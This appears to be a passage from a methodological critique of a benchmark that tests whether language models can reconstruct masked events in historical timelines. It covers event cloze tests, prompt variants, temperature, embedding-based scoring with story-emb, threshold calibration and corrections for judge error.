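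Models have also done well on records with a regular layout, though simpler programs can do better. *The American Medical Directory Panel* (2026) compared several methods with a manual transcription of a 1921 directory of doctors. A model that read the page images reached 94.1 percent precision and recall, while a program with fixed rules reached 96.7 percent precision and 97.5 percent recall. In *Creating a Historical Migration Dataset from Finnish Church Records, 1800-1920* (2025), a method that used a language model to correct the years on each page had precision above 91 percent and recall above 83 percent.

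Dates are much harder to recover from a narrative. *AI Historian* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the *Shiji*, a history of early China that scatters the events of one life across the biographies of several people. Experts assigned a range of months to each of 244 sentences. An answer's score was the number of months it shared with the experts' range, divided by the total number of months covered by either. For example, if the experts chose March to June and a system chose May to August, the ranges shared two months out of six, so the score was 33 percent.

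A model given one direct prompt to date everything scored 17.1 percent and often put sentences in the wrong historical period. People working without AI scored 81.3 percent. A system that split the work into steps, including checking whether two biographies described the same event, scored 86.2 percent. On cases that required evidence from more than one biography, the system's score fell to 71.2 percent, compared with 67.1 percent for people and 11.1 percent for the direct prompt. The step-by-step system also beat direct prompting with each of five other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

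Sui and colleagues used the single-prompt design that did so badly here. Most of their dates may still be right, because a letter or a newspaper usually carries a date, while the *Shiji* often gives only hints. Their experts also judged 98.3 percent of events correct, which is evidence against a similarly high error rate if they checked the dates too. But the comparison suggests that merging and dating events from several documents is the weakest part of the procedure, and that splitting it into separate steps would be worth the extra work.

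Facts that a document only implies also cause errors. *Overview of HIPE-2026* (Opitz, Ehrmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which systems had to work out from old newspapers where people had been and when. One notice from 1920 named Tom Scarlett as the court clerk of Putnam County, Tennessee, and announced a sale at the courthouse in Cookeville. The organisers judged that the notice placed Scarlett in the county but not in Cookeville. Of 45 submitted predictions, 71 percent put him in the town, either definitely or probably.

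People also find such questions hard. In a pilot reported in *CLEF HIPE-2026* (2026), annotators agreed fairly well on whether a person had ever been at a place, with a kappa of 0.7 to 0.9. Kappa fell as low as 0.4 when they judged whether the person was there around the date of publication. Sui and colleagues avoid many of these disputes by accepting only what a document explicitly supports. As a result, a timeline omits things any reader would infer, but *Explicit vs. Implicit Biographies* (2025) notes that models often have trouble with implied facts anyway.

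A subtler risk of letting a model write the answers is that the summaries reflect o3's wording and its criteria for what counts as an event, which other OpenAI models may share. Of those models, GPT-5-chat got the highest scores on the test, but GPT-4o did no better than several models from other companies, so any advantage for OpenAI models is probably small. Sui and colleagues don't report testing for one. Having people reword a sample of the events and then scoring the models again would show whether the ranking depends on o3's style.

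### Timelines by historians and from databases

Lu and colleagues describe the Chinese tradition of biographical chronologies, in which historians arrange a person's actions, associations and writings by date. In the best chronologies, they name their sources and explain why they chose one date over another. o3's timelines lack this explanation, since a confidence label and a brief note can't replace an argument about which source to believe.

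Building timelines by hand is slow. Lu and colleagues' system took two days to process about 1.2 million characters of historical text covering 73 people, work they estimate would take one researcher 169 working days. *Paths to Power*, a database of government ministers in 141 countries, took more than 30 research assistants over five years, according to Zhu and colleagues. Such projects also tend to cover powerful people, whose careers are easiest to document.

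Structured databases avoid most of that labour. *HistoryBankQA* (2025) collects more than 10 million events in ten languages from Wikipedia's "On This Day" pages and fact boxes. It would be a poor source for a missing-event test about unknown people, such as village teachers, because models train on Wikipedia and few such people appear there. *GuideLLM* (2025), a study of AI interviewers, took its events from autobiographies by finding each date and summarising the paragraph around it. This method is simple and keeps every event close to its source. However, it misses anything the writer didn't date and works only for people who wrote autobiographies.

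A test of 156 people is small enough to check by hand. Zhu and colleagues assume that a skilled coder needs 15 minutes for each official's profile, which would come to 39 hours for 156 people. Archive documents are slower to read, but even at two hours a person the work would take about eight full-time weeks. Every event already comes with a quotation and a source, so historians wouldn't have to start from nothing.

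A second model would be a risky substitute for that check. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers planted wrong publication dates for ten documents in a table and had a model review it. The model accepted nine of the wrong dates. It also missed swapped columns and rows, and cited page numbers to support the misplaced entries.

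## Masking an event and asking for it

A researcher can hide one event in a timeline and ask a model to write it. Researchers first used this format on newspaper stories, before today's language models existed, and found that a program could do well by always guessing something common. A test built on people's lives could have the same problem, since many lives contain the same jobs, moves and speeches.

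### Ranking a missing verb

In the original cloze test, a reader filled in a word removed from a sentence. In 2008 Chambers and Jurafsky, in *Unsupervised Learning of Narrative Event Chains*, removed an event instead. They wanted a program to learn from newspapers which events usually go together, such as an arrest, a conviction and a sentencing. Researchers call a typical sequence like this a script.

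The program followed one person, the protagonist, through each article and recorded every verb involving that person, along with the person's grammatical role. *Behind the Scenes of an Evolving Event Cloze Test* (Chambers, 2017) gives an example in which the police arrest Jon, who escapes and then flees the country. His chain is "arrested Jon", "Jon escaped" and "Jon fled". If the test hides "Jon escaped", the program has to rank every event in its vocabulary by how well it fits the other two.

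It ranks them by pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which compares how often two events involve the same person with how often they would do so by chance:

pmi(a, b) = log [P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

P(a, b) is the probability of finding events a and b together, and P(a) and P(b) are their individual probabilities. A positive PMI means the two events occur together more often than they would by chance. A candidate's score is the sum of its PMI with each known event in the chain.

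The table below uses invented figures to rank three candidates for Jon's missing event. A ratio of 10 means that two events occur together ten times as often as they would by chance. The PMI is the natural logarithm of the ratio.

| Candidate | Ratio with "arrested Jon" | PMI | Ratio with "Jon fled" | PMI | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jon escaped | 10 | 2.30 | 20 | 3.00 | 5.30 |
| Jon said | 1.2 | 0.18 | 1 | 0 | 0.18 |
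| Jon opened | 0.5 | −0.69 | 1 | 0 | −0.69 |

Suppose "said" is 50 times as common as "escaped" and appears with "arrested" six times as often. "Said" still ranks lower than "escaped" because a verb that common appears with almost everything.

Chambers and Jurafsky trained the program on about a million news articles. They tested it on 69 others, from which people had extracted the events by hand. Hiding each event in turn gave 740 questions. A version that ignored grammatical roles ranked the hidden verb 1,160th on average out of about 9,000. A simpler program, which counted verbs that appeared in the same article regardless of who was involved, ranked it 1,826th on average. Following one person therefore improved the average rank by more than a third.

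A rank of 1,160 is a poor guess by everyday standards. Chambers and Jurafsky offered the task only as a way to compare programs, and didn't claim that even people could solve it. *Critical Confabulation* reports the percentage of masked events that a model matches, which looks more like an exam mark, but a historian shown the same five sentences might also fail to guess the sixth.

### From verbs to sentences

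A ranked list becomes unworkable once events include more detail than a verb, because it would need a separate entry for every combination of words, such as putting money in a clubhouse or putting a robber in jail. *What Happens Next?* (Granroth-Wilding and Clark, 2016) therefore made the test multiple choice, with one real event and four taken at random from elsewhere in the news.

One question concerns a man named Giardino. The program is told that he died, attended a reunion, was appointed to a board and proposed a cut, among other events. It must pick the masked event from five choices: he received a response, drove a mile, seemed, discovered the truth or modernised a procedure. A program that picks at random is right 20 percent of the time. Drawing the wrong choices at random can make the question too easy, because a program can reject an event from an unrelated story without knowing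 much about the man's life.

People wrote the questions for the Story Cloze Test. Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues (2016), in *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*, paid online workers to write about 50,000 five-sentence stories about everyday life. In the test, a program reads four sentences of a story and picks the right ending from two. The 3,742 test questions have clear answers, unlike questions about what happens next in a real life. Mostafazadeh, Roth and colleagues (2017), in *LSDSem 2017 Shared Task*, put human performance on the test at 100 percent.

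A model can't make anything up in either multiple-choice test. Pichotta and Mooney (2016), in *Using Sentence-Level LSTM Language Models for Script Inference*, came closer to the historical test by having neural networks write the next sentence of a Wikipedia article. They scored the results with BLEU, a machine translation measure that counts short runs of words shared with the real sentence. The best network scored 5.2 out of 100, compared with 1.9 for repeating the previous sentence.

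One article reported that a man named White died two days after Curly Bill shot him. The network predicted that the next sentence would describe White's burial in a cemetery. In the actual next sentence, White testified before his death that he thought the pistol had gone off by accident. The burial is a sensible guess, but it still counts against the network. Pichotta and Mooney explain the low scores partly by noting that a sentence is seldom predictable from the text before it, and that "if it were, it would likely not be stated".

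People tend to write down what they find worth recording, so the events in an archive timeline may be less predictable than the life they come from.

### Why common guesses score well

*Script Induction as Language Modeling* (Rudinger, Rastogi and colleagues, 2015) raised doubts about the original test. The paper used 17,836 questions and a list of 12,452 possible events. PMI ranked the missing event 1,115th on average, while a program that ignored the chain and listed events from most to least common ranked it 400th. The best result, 292nd, came from a small language model trained to predict the next event in a chain.

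Rudinger and colleagues concluded that either language models are a better way to learn scripts or the test doesn't measure knowledge of scripts.

Chambers argued that the test had gone wrong because later researchers changed it. Computer programs now produced the questions, which contained the programs' errors, and repeated events were kept in each chain. One chain had ten events, five of which were "X said". A program that always answered "X said" would get half of those questions right. Under the 2008 rules, which counted each event once, it would get one in six right.

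Common events also explained why PMI had done so badly. PMI tends to favour rare events, so it almost never guessed "said". In Chambers's own experiment, the right answer was among its top 50 guesses only 3.8 percent of the time. When he excluded very rare events from its guesses, the figure rose to 39.1 percent, compared with 33.8 percent for guessing by frequency alone. He recommended that people choose the test events and leave out uninformative ones such as reporting verbs.

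Weber, Rudinger and Van Durme (2020), in *Causal Inference of Script Knowledge*, measured the effect of common answers directly. They built tests from novels, then removed questions in stages if their answers were among the most common events. The table shows the percentage of questions for which each method had the right answer among its top 100 guesses.

| Method | All events | Without the top 50 | Without the top 100 | Without the top 200 | Without the top 500 |
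|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 65.3 | 28.1 | 9.7 | 1.7 | 0.25 |
| PMI | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| Causal method | 5.6 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 | 9.1 |

The language model's lead came almost entirely from common events. The model was small by current standards, so its failure on rarer events doesn't predict how GPT-5 would behave. But the experiment shows that a model can have a high average score and still fail almost completely on the events that make a story distinctive.

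The causal method in the last row addresses a related weakness. People often eat popcorn at films and sometimes cry at sad ones, so popcorn and crying may appear together in stories even though neither leads to the other. Weber and colleagues estimated how much inserting one event into a story would change the chance of the next. Human judges then rated pairs of events by how likely the second was to follow from the first. The causal method's pairs averaged 49.7 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for the language model's and 34.9 for PMI's.

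### Common events in a life

Biographies have their own equivalents of "X said". *Temporal Event Knowledge Acquisition via Identifying Narratives* (Yao and Huang, 2018) uses a newspaper's account of Michael Kennedy to show that lives can follow a regular pattern. He graduated from Harvard in 1980, married in 1981, went to law school, worked briefly for a law firm and joined a non-profit company, which he took over from his brother in 1988. If the test hid law school, a model could guess it from the job at the law firm, but it would have much more trouble guessing that the company delivered heating fuel to the poor.

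The objection that the cloze test only measures language modelling has less force here, since Sui and colleagues set out to study language models, but it still affects what a hit means. Models learn what usually happens, so they score best on lives that resemble other lives. A model that assigned every teacher the same career would score well on conventional teachers and badly on unusual ones, and its average score wouldn't show the difference.

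A free-text answer can't score well just by being common as easily as "X said" did, because it has to resemble a whole sentence. But a stock sentence such as "She gives a speech on education" might be similar enough to many masked events to count as a hit. The published results compare models and prompts with each other but don't include a score for stock answers.

As a control, a researcher could reuse the models' existing answers, comparing the one written for Hester Vann's evening class, for example, with masked events from other people's timelines, matched for event type and decade. If 15 percent of these mismatched pairs counted as hits, sentences that would suit almost anyone could produce a score of about 15 percent. Reporting common and unusual events separately, as Weber and colleagues did, would also help.

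### The historical task in notation

Sui and colleagues write the timeline of a person n as a list of k pairs, each with a date t and a one-sentence event e:

T(n) = ⟨(t₁, e₁), (t₂, e₂), …, (tₖ, eₖ)⟩

To create a question, they replace one event, eₘ, with a placeholder and leave its date in place:

C(n, m) = ⟨(t₁, e₁), …, (tₘ, placeholder), …, (tₖ, eₖ)⟩

The model receives C(n, m) with an instruction and returns a sentence, êₘ. The answer is a hit if its embedding similarity to the masked event reaches the threshold, ε:

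sim(êₘ, eₘ) ≥ ε

Vann's timeline has five events, so k is 5. Her evening class is the third, so m is 3. Masking each event in turn produces five questions, and the class is a clue in the four that mask a different event.

The base instruction is to provide the "exact missing event summary". Asking for the exact summary is strange, because the model cannot know the wording o3 chose. The word "exact" also implies that an answer exists and that the model should be able to supply it.

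The model can read what happened after the masked event, so it can often work backwards from a result to its cause, which is easier than predicting what somebody will do next. Including later events is still a reasonable choice, because a historian with a gap in the sources would also use later evidence.

Sui and colleagues give the date because language models often have trouble putting events in order. But a date can also help identify the event. If the masked event in a civil rights activist's timeline was on 28 August 1963, a model could guess the March on Washington without using the rest of the timeline. The precision of a date may also be a clue, since an exact day may suggest a public occasion and a bare year could suggest a job. Repeating the test without dates would measure how much they help the model guess the event.

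The models get no worked examples and answer without reasoning step by step. Sui and colleagues cite research in which such reasoning helped mainly with mathematics and logic and did little for stories. They also switched off the reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models. Many current models reason before answering by default, which might help them detect clues that these models missed, or detect that the clues are too weak to support any answer.

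### What the event-type hint adds

Half of the experiments also give the model the masked event's type. For Vann's class the hint is "agentive", which rules out little because it covers most of what a person does. A "role" hint narrows the answer much more.

Under the base prompt, all 18 models in the published table improve, and their average rises by 4.1 percentage points, from 40.4 to 44.5 percent. Of the table's 126 combinations of model and prompt, 107 improve, but only 79 do so by 2 points or more, and the average gain across all 126 is 2.8 points. Sui and colleagues describe the gains as more uniform than this, writing that almost all combinations gain between 2 and 10 points.

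| Event type | Hits without hint | Hits with hint | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 42.2% | 47.3% | 5.1 |
| Relational | 39.4% | 43.4% | 4.0 |
| Agentive | 37.0% | 38.5% | 1.5 |
| Observational | 35.7% | 36.7% | 1.0 |
| Cognitive | 24.3% | 25.4% | 1.1 |

Some of the gain on roles may come from matching the form of the masked event rather than its content. A model told that the answer is a role can write a sentence like "Vann becomes superintendent of schools", which is closer to a masked appointment than any sentence about an action would be. The hint also comes from the hidden answer, and a historian facing a real gap wouldn't know whether the missing event was an appointment or a change of mind, so the scores without the hint better reflect that situation.

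### Prompts that encourage invention

Sui and colleagues added six prompts to the base instruction, one at a time. Most came from earlier studies of hallucination or creativity. The averages below, calculated from their table of 18 models, don't support their conclusion that prompts which explicitly steer models towards hallucination "reliably improve confabulation performance".

| Prompt | What it adds | Average without hint | Average with hint | Models above the base prompt, without hint |
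|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Nothing | 40.4% | 44.5% | – |
| Confabulation | The group's own definition of confabulation | 40.7% | 43.8% | 10 |
| Null-shot | An instruction to use a named document, which the model doesn't have | 42.0% | 45.1% | 14 |
| Eccentric | The role of a historian who makes bold inferences for The 1619 Project | 36.8% | 37.4% | 8 |
| LLM-Discussion | The role of a historian and storyteller for The 1619 Project, in a group discussion | 41.8% | 42.5% | 12 |
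| HaluEval | A request for a plausible but false answer | 24.1% | 28.0% | 0 |
| Human-oriented | A request for something clever, humorous, original, compelling or interesting | 40.1% | 44.1% | 10 |

Without the hint, the confabulation prompt gains 0.3 points and the human-oriented prompt loses 0.3. The 156 timelines probably contain about a thousand events, so a difference of 0.3 points is about three answers per model. With the hint, only the null-shot prompt scores higher on average than the base prompt, by 0.7 points.

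The eccentric prompt's average should exclude two Gemma 2 models, because the prompt made them produce text that the scoring program couldn't read. With that correction, it averages 41.0 percent, compared with 40.5 for the base prompt. With the hint, it averages 41.9 percent, compared with 44.8 for the base prompt. Its effect also varied widely between models, so testing only one could be misleading. Without the hint, it raised the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 from 33.8 to 49.1 percent but lowered the 32-billion version from 44.9 to 37.3.

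Null-shot is the only prompt that helped fairly consistently. It beat the base prompt in 14 of 18 models, both with and without the hint. If the models were independent and the prompt made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3 percent of the time. But many of the models belong to the same families and all answered the same questions, so they aren't independent, and the evidence is weaker than the 3 percent figure suggests.

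Even if the gain is real, invention may not be the cause. The original null-shot prompt tells a model to consult a section of examples that doesn't exist. Sui and colleagues adapted it by naming a document from the archive, along with its collection and year of publication. The model can't read the document, but the title still gives it real information. If Amos Teale's letter had appeared in a book called *Night Schools of the River Towns*, the title would almost give away Vann's evening class.

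The eccentric and LLM-Discussion prompts also add context by mentioning The 1619 Project, the *New York Times* study of slavery and its place in American history. From this, the model could infer that the timeline probably concerns Black history, which the five sentences alone might not reveal, and become more likely to suggest events that were common in that history. The confabulation and human-oriented prompts mention neither a source nor the project, and they made almost no difference.

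A researcher could separate the two explanations by giving the model the title, collection and year as plain facts, without pretending that it can read the document. If the gain remained, context would explain it. A second version could keep the appeal for bold storytelling and leave out The 1619 Project.

Of the six prompts, HaluEval has the most explicit instruction to hallucinate, and it lowered every model's score. This is partly because a model that follows the instruction should avoid its best guess. Phi-4 scored unusually low because it often refused, but even without it the HaluEval average was only 25.2 percent, compared with 40.2 percent for the base prompt.

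Asking the models for false answers lowered the hit rate by about 15 points, which suggests that many of their ordinary answers are informed guesses they can avoid on request. If they had no idea which events were likely, the request would have made little difference. But about a quarter of the answers that were supposed to be false still counted as hits. A model that doesn't know what happened can't be sure of avoiding it, and a scoring rule that accepts loose matches would increase the number of hits.

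The ranking of prompts was only moderately consistent across models. Kendall's W, which is 0 when there is no agreement and 1 when all rankings are identical, was 0.403. HaluEval's consistently poor results must account for some of this agreement, so the order of the other prompts is of little use in choosing one for a particular model.

Asking for creativity made little difference, which may be the most useful finding for anyone trying to reduce invention. The base instruction already gives the models no option to abstain, so they may have been guessing as freely as they could before being asked to. The eccentric prompt goes further and tells an uncertain model to "commit confidently to bold, creative inference". None of the six prompts invites abstention, so the results don't show how many of the guesses depend on the demand for an answer.

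### Changing the randomness

A language model usually has several plausible candidates for each next word. In the main experiment, Sui and colleagues made the models always take the likeliest one, so that the same question would give the same answer every time. They then tried three levels of randomness, which they controlled with a setting called temperature. If candidate i has a raw score of zᵢ, its probability at temperature T is:

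pᵢ = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

The sum covers all the candidates. Suppose there are only two, with probabilities of 80 and 20 percent at a temperature of 1. The more likely candidate's probability rises to 99.9 percent at 0.2 and 88 percent at 0.7, and falls to 76 percent at 1.2. Small changes at each word can add up over a sentence because every word affects the ones that follow.

The researchers tested ten open models at these three temperatures. Compared with the main experiment, the average score fell by 0.3 points at a temperature of 0.2, 0.8 points at 0.7 and 2.3 points at 1.2. The lowest setting was unlikely to change much, because the models could choose only from the most likely words that together made up 90 percent of the probability. In the example above, that would leave one candidate at 0.2. At 1.2, Mistral's model lost an average of 4.4 points over the seven prompts, while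 the newer Qwen3 model lost 0.3.

Randomness therefore has a small effect on how often models match the record, but individual answers can still change. At a higher temperature, a model could lose a hit on one event, gain a hit on another, and replace every miss with a different invention without changing its score. A low temperature makes a model repeat the same guess without making it more cautious.

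Stability matters because Farquhar and colleagues' definition of confabulation covers wrong answers that may change when the model runs again. Testing it would require several answers to each question. Suppose a model answers the question about May 1878 ten times. If it gives ten different events, it is probably choosing among them more or less at random. If it writes about an evening class every time, either the clues strongly suggest one or the model associates teachers with evening classes. A second run on the timeline of a teacher who never held an evening class would help to tell which.

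## Scoring a free-text answer

The masked event in Hester Vann's timeline is "Vann opens an evening reading class for laundry workers in a church basement." The answer "Vann starts night lessons to teach washerwomen to read" describes the same event but shares only the word "Vann" with it. A measure that counts shared words, such as BLEU, would score the answer close to zero. Sui and colleagues therefore used embedding similarity, which compares meaning instead of wording.

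### Measuring the angle between two sentences

An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers. Its developers train it to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Each list acts like an arrow pointing in some direction, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how nearly they point the same way:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of arrow a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The invented embeddings below have three numbers each, while real ones have thousands.

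| Sentence | Embedding | Length | Cosine with the masked event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked event: an evening reading class | (2, 1, 2) | 3 | 9 ÷ 9 = 1 |
| Answer: night lessons for washerwomen | (1, 2, 2) | 3 | 8 ÷ 9 = 0.89 |
| Answer: an article on laundry workers' pay | (2, 2, −1) | 3 | 4 ÷ 9 = 0.44 |

Sui and colleagues multiply the cosine by 100 and use a threshold of 73.13, so the night lessons would be a hit at 89 and the article a miss at 44. A score of 73.13 means that the two sentences' arrows are 43 degrees apart, not that the sentences share 73 percent of their meaning. Whether 43 degrees is close depends on how far apart the embedding model places unrelated sentences.

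### What story-emb learned

The study uses the embedding model story-emb. Hatzel and Biemann (2024) developed it in *Story Embeddings* to recognise a plot in a new setting, such as a love story moved from the countryside to outer space. They trained it on *Tell Me Again!*, their collection of 96,831 summaries of 29,505 fictional stories. The summaries come from Wikipedia in five languages, translated into English where necessary, so the collection often has several accounts of the same plot in different words.

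Hatzel and Biemann trained story-emb from E5, a general-purpose embedding model, on batches of 1,000 pairs of summaries, each pair describing the same work. Training moved embeddings of the same work closer together and those of different works further apart. The model could have learned to match summaries by character names, since two summaries that mention Ahab are probably about the same novel, so they replaced the names in each training summary with others. On test summaries with replaced names, story-emb's closest match was another summary of the same work 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 33.2 percent for E5.

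Sui and colleagues chose story-emb for this emphasis on plot. An ordinary embedding model might give a high score to any sentence about laundry workers and reading, whatever happens in it.

But a one-sentence event has very little plot. "Vann becomes superintendent of schools", for example, has no sequence of events to compare with another. The training summaries were 10 to 50 sentences long, and Hatzel and Biemann deliberately left out very short synopses.

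Some evidence suggests that story-emb can handle shorter texts. It chose the right ending for 89.2 percent of the five-sentence stories in a development set for the Story Cloze Test, without training for that task. In another experiment, it was used to find similar pairs among three-sentence summaries of passages from detective novels. Hatzel rated similarity from 1 to 10, giving an average of 6.6 to a sample of its closest pairs and 3.6 to a sample of its most distant ones. E5's averages were 5.8 and 4.6. The wider gap between story-emb's averages suggests that it judged the summaries' similarity better than E5 did, though the samples were small and Hatzel was rating his own model.

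Story-emb gives names less weight than E5 does. Hatzel and Biemann estimated how much different kinds of words contributed to similarity in 50 ordinary sentences. On average, a person's name contributed 0.0004 in E5 and 0.0001 in story-emb, while an organisation's name contributed 0.0016 and 0.0005. Giving names less weight is useful for matching novels but risky for history, where working with Amos Teale and working with a local pastor are different events. The contribution of dates rose from 0.0028 to 0.0043 because the training data hadn't replaced them, which Hatzel and Biemann call an unwanted side effect. In the missing-event test, a model could score higher by repeating the date from the prompt if the hidden sentence also mentions it.

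*SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026), a later competition, tested story-emb on summaries of four to eight sentences. The task was to choose which of two stories was closer to a third. In one example, the third story is about Anna, who loses her purse and gets it back from Dan. In the first option, Brian finds his own lost backpack after a long search. In the second, Karen finds Alex's lost ring and gives it back. The second option is correct because a helper returns the lost item, as in Anna's story.

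Story-emb chose correctly 63.25 percent of the time, compared with 66.75 percent for E5 and 50 percent for guessing. The comparison is unfair to story-emb because the organisers selected stories that it had scored as similar, and the gap is only 14 questions out of 400. Still, story-emb's advantage over its parent model depends on the task.

Few results concern non-fiction. *nlptuducd at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (Younus and Qureshi, 2025) used story embeddings to identify the narratives that news articles promote. Its F1 of 0.226 beat the competition's baseline but is too low to give much confidence in the method. The best evidence for using story-emb on archive events is the small set of human labels that Sui and colleagues collected to set their threshold.

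### Setting the threshold

A history undergraduate compared the answers with the masked events for the 30 timelines that the experts had also reviewed. The student marked an answer 1 if it captured the gist of the masked event, and 0 if it gave a different action, outcome or key person, or changed the time or place enough to make it a different event. The student was also instructed not to give too much weight to wording. With a median of six events per timeline, this probably produced about 200 labels.

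Sui and colleagues then tried different thresholds and kept the one whose hits and misses agreed best with the student's labels. They measured agreement by macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall for one class of answers:

F1 = 2 × correct ÷ (2 × correct + wrongly included + wrongly left out)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for matches and the F1 for non-matches, so both classes count equally even if one is rarer. A perfect scorer would get 1. The best threshold, 73.13, gave a macro-F1 of 0.805.

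This is reasonable agreement, but the reported hit rate could still be wrong. In the invented example below, a person judged that 80 of 200 answers match their masked events, so the true hit rate is 40 percent. Sensitivity is the share of real matches that the scorer accepts, and specificity is the share of non-matches that it rejects.

| | Strict scorer | Lenient scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, out of 80 matches | 56 | 70 |
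| Accepted, out of 120 non-matches | 13 | 29 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 87.5% |
| Specificity | 89% | 76% |
| F1 for matches | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| F1 for non-matches | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Reported hit rate | 34.5% | 49.5% |

The two scorers have the same macro-F1, but one counts too few hits and the other too many. Sui and colleagues could calculate sensitivity and specificity from the labels they already have, but they publish neither, so readers can't tell which of the two their scorer resembles.

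The 0.805 is probably a little high, because the researchers appear to have measured it on the same labels they used to choose the threshold. The effect should be small, since they had only one number to tune. Testing the threshold on new timelines would show whether the figure is too high.

It is also unclear how often another person would agree with the student. In the SemEval competition, agreement between annotators was only 0.33 (Krippendorff's alpha), and the organisers estimate that a single annotator was right about 78 percent of the time. Those questions were unusually hard because the organisers had dropped any on which two language models agreed. Judging whether two sentences describe the same event should be easier, but there was no second annotator to show by how much.

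The threshold also discards information, because an answer that scores 73.0 counts as a miss, just like one that scores 10. About 200 labels aren't enough to determine the best threshold to two decimal places, so the researchers could report how many hits each model would get at 70 and at 76. If the models' ranking changed between those thresholds, small differences between models would mean little.

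### Correcting for scoring errors

When a scorer makes mistakes, the reported hit rate is a mixture of real matches and false ones. If p is the reported rate and θ the true rate, then:

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for θ to obtain the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a correction from 1978:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

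If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8, a reported rate of 40 percent implies a true rate of (0.4 − 0.2) ÷ 0.6, or about 33 percent. A reported rate of 60 percent implies a true rate of about 67 percent.

In the first result, if 100 of 300 answers really match, the scorer accepts 80 of them, along with 40 of the 200 that don't match. That makes 120 hits, or 40 percent of the answers, and a third of those hits are false.

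*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that imperfect scorers overestimate weak models and underestimate strong ones. If a scorer correctly labels 80 percent of the answers that match the record and 80 percent of those that don't, a model that never matched the record would still score 20 percent. The two kinds of mistake cancel out when the model's true rate is 50 percent.

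The "true rate" here is only the rate at which the student would have called the answers matches.

A corrected rate is also less certain than it looks, because the error rates are themselves estimates. Suppose a test has 1,000 answers and 190 human labels, and a third of the labels are matches. With sensitivity and specificity again measured at 0.8, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 22 to 44 percent around the corrected 33 percent. More answers from the model would hardly narrow the interval, since most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of labels.

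One published result puts a lower bound on the scorer's specificity. When Sui and colleagues asked for plausible but false answers, the July 2025 version of Qwen3-4B scored 11.4 percent. The scorer therefore wrongly accepted at most about 11 percent of the non-matching answers, so its specificity on them was at least about 89 percent. It could be lower on ordinary answers, which are meant to resemble the hidden event.

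Error rates that vary in this way can distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each match 40 percent of events and the scorer's sensitivity is 0.8 for both. If its specificity is 0.9 for one and 0.75 for the other, their reported scores will be 38 and 47 percent. That 9-point gap is larger than GPT-5-chat's 3.9-point lead over the next model under the base prompt without a hint.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case of this in biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but two language models acting as judges scored it 11.5 and 12.7 points lower. Fiedler measured the judges' quality with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a useless judge scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The judges' J was 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's. Correcting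 both models' scores with the same error rates widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 21.8 and 33.0 points.

This problem could affect Sui and colleagues' scores because the student labeled only answers from OLMo-2-32B, under the base prompt and without the event-type hint. They describe the threshold as specific to each model when setting out the task, but they used 73.13 for every model and prompt. A model that writes longer or vaguer sentences than OLMo-2-32B, or a prompt that encourages a grander style, could produce more false hits or more false misses.

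The remedy is to label some answers from every model. Labeling 50 from each of the 18 models, 900 in total, would take 15 hours at a minute each. This would give only a rough error rate for any one model, but it could reveal a difference as large as the one Fiedler found.

### How well a bad answer would score

A hit rate of 40 percent would be impressive if unrelated sentences almost never passed the threshold, but less so if they passed 30 percent of the time. Sui and colleagues report no such baseline. Other tests have needed one. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pick answers on MMLU-Pro without seeing the questions. It got 41 percent right, compared with the 10 percent expected from random guessing among the ten choices.

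One useful baseline would be to submit another event from the same timeline as the answer. In Vann's case, that could be "Vann watches three laundry workers read aloud at a church meeting." This differs from the opening of the evening class, but it has the same protagonist and also mentions laundry workers, reading and a church, so it might well pass. The student reported that OLMo-2-32B often repeated events or assigned them to the wrong date, so some of its hits may have been other events from the timeline.

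This baseline needs no new answers from any model. A timeline of six events contains 15 pairs, so the 156 timelines should yield well over 2,000. A program could calculate the similarity of each pair and count how many reach 73.13. Somebody should then read a sample of the pairs that pass to separate the false hits from the few that may be duplicates o3 failed to merge.

Stock sentences would make another baseline. A researcher could write one for each event type and compare it with every masked event of that type. To give the guesser a fairer chance, the researcher could study half of the timelines before writing the sentences, then test them on the other half.

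A third comparison would give the model only the date of the masked event. If the model scored 25 percent this way and 40 percent with the full timeline, the other events would have added 15 points. The other 25 points would come from general knowledge, the date and the scorer's tolerance.

These baselines also help estimate specificity. If 15 percent of unrelated pairs pass, the scorer rejects 85 percent of unrelated answers. Its specificity is likely to be lower on a model's wrong answers, because a model that has read the timeline will write something closer to the hidden event than a random sentence.

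### Grading and comparing by hand

The student who labelled the answers found yes-or-no labels too harsh on answers that were largely right but got one critical detail wrong. Sui and colleagues suggest that future work use a graded scale or several separate criteria.

A scale from 0 to 4 would let a rater distinguish an evening class on the wrong subject from an article about pay. But Hatzel and colleagues point out that raters find it hard to use a scale consistently, so one person's 3 may be another's 2. For this reason, they asked in their competition which of two stories was closer to a third.

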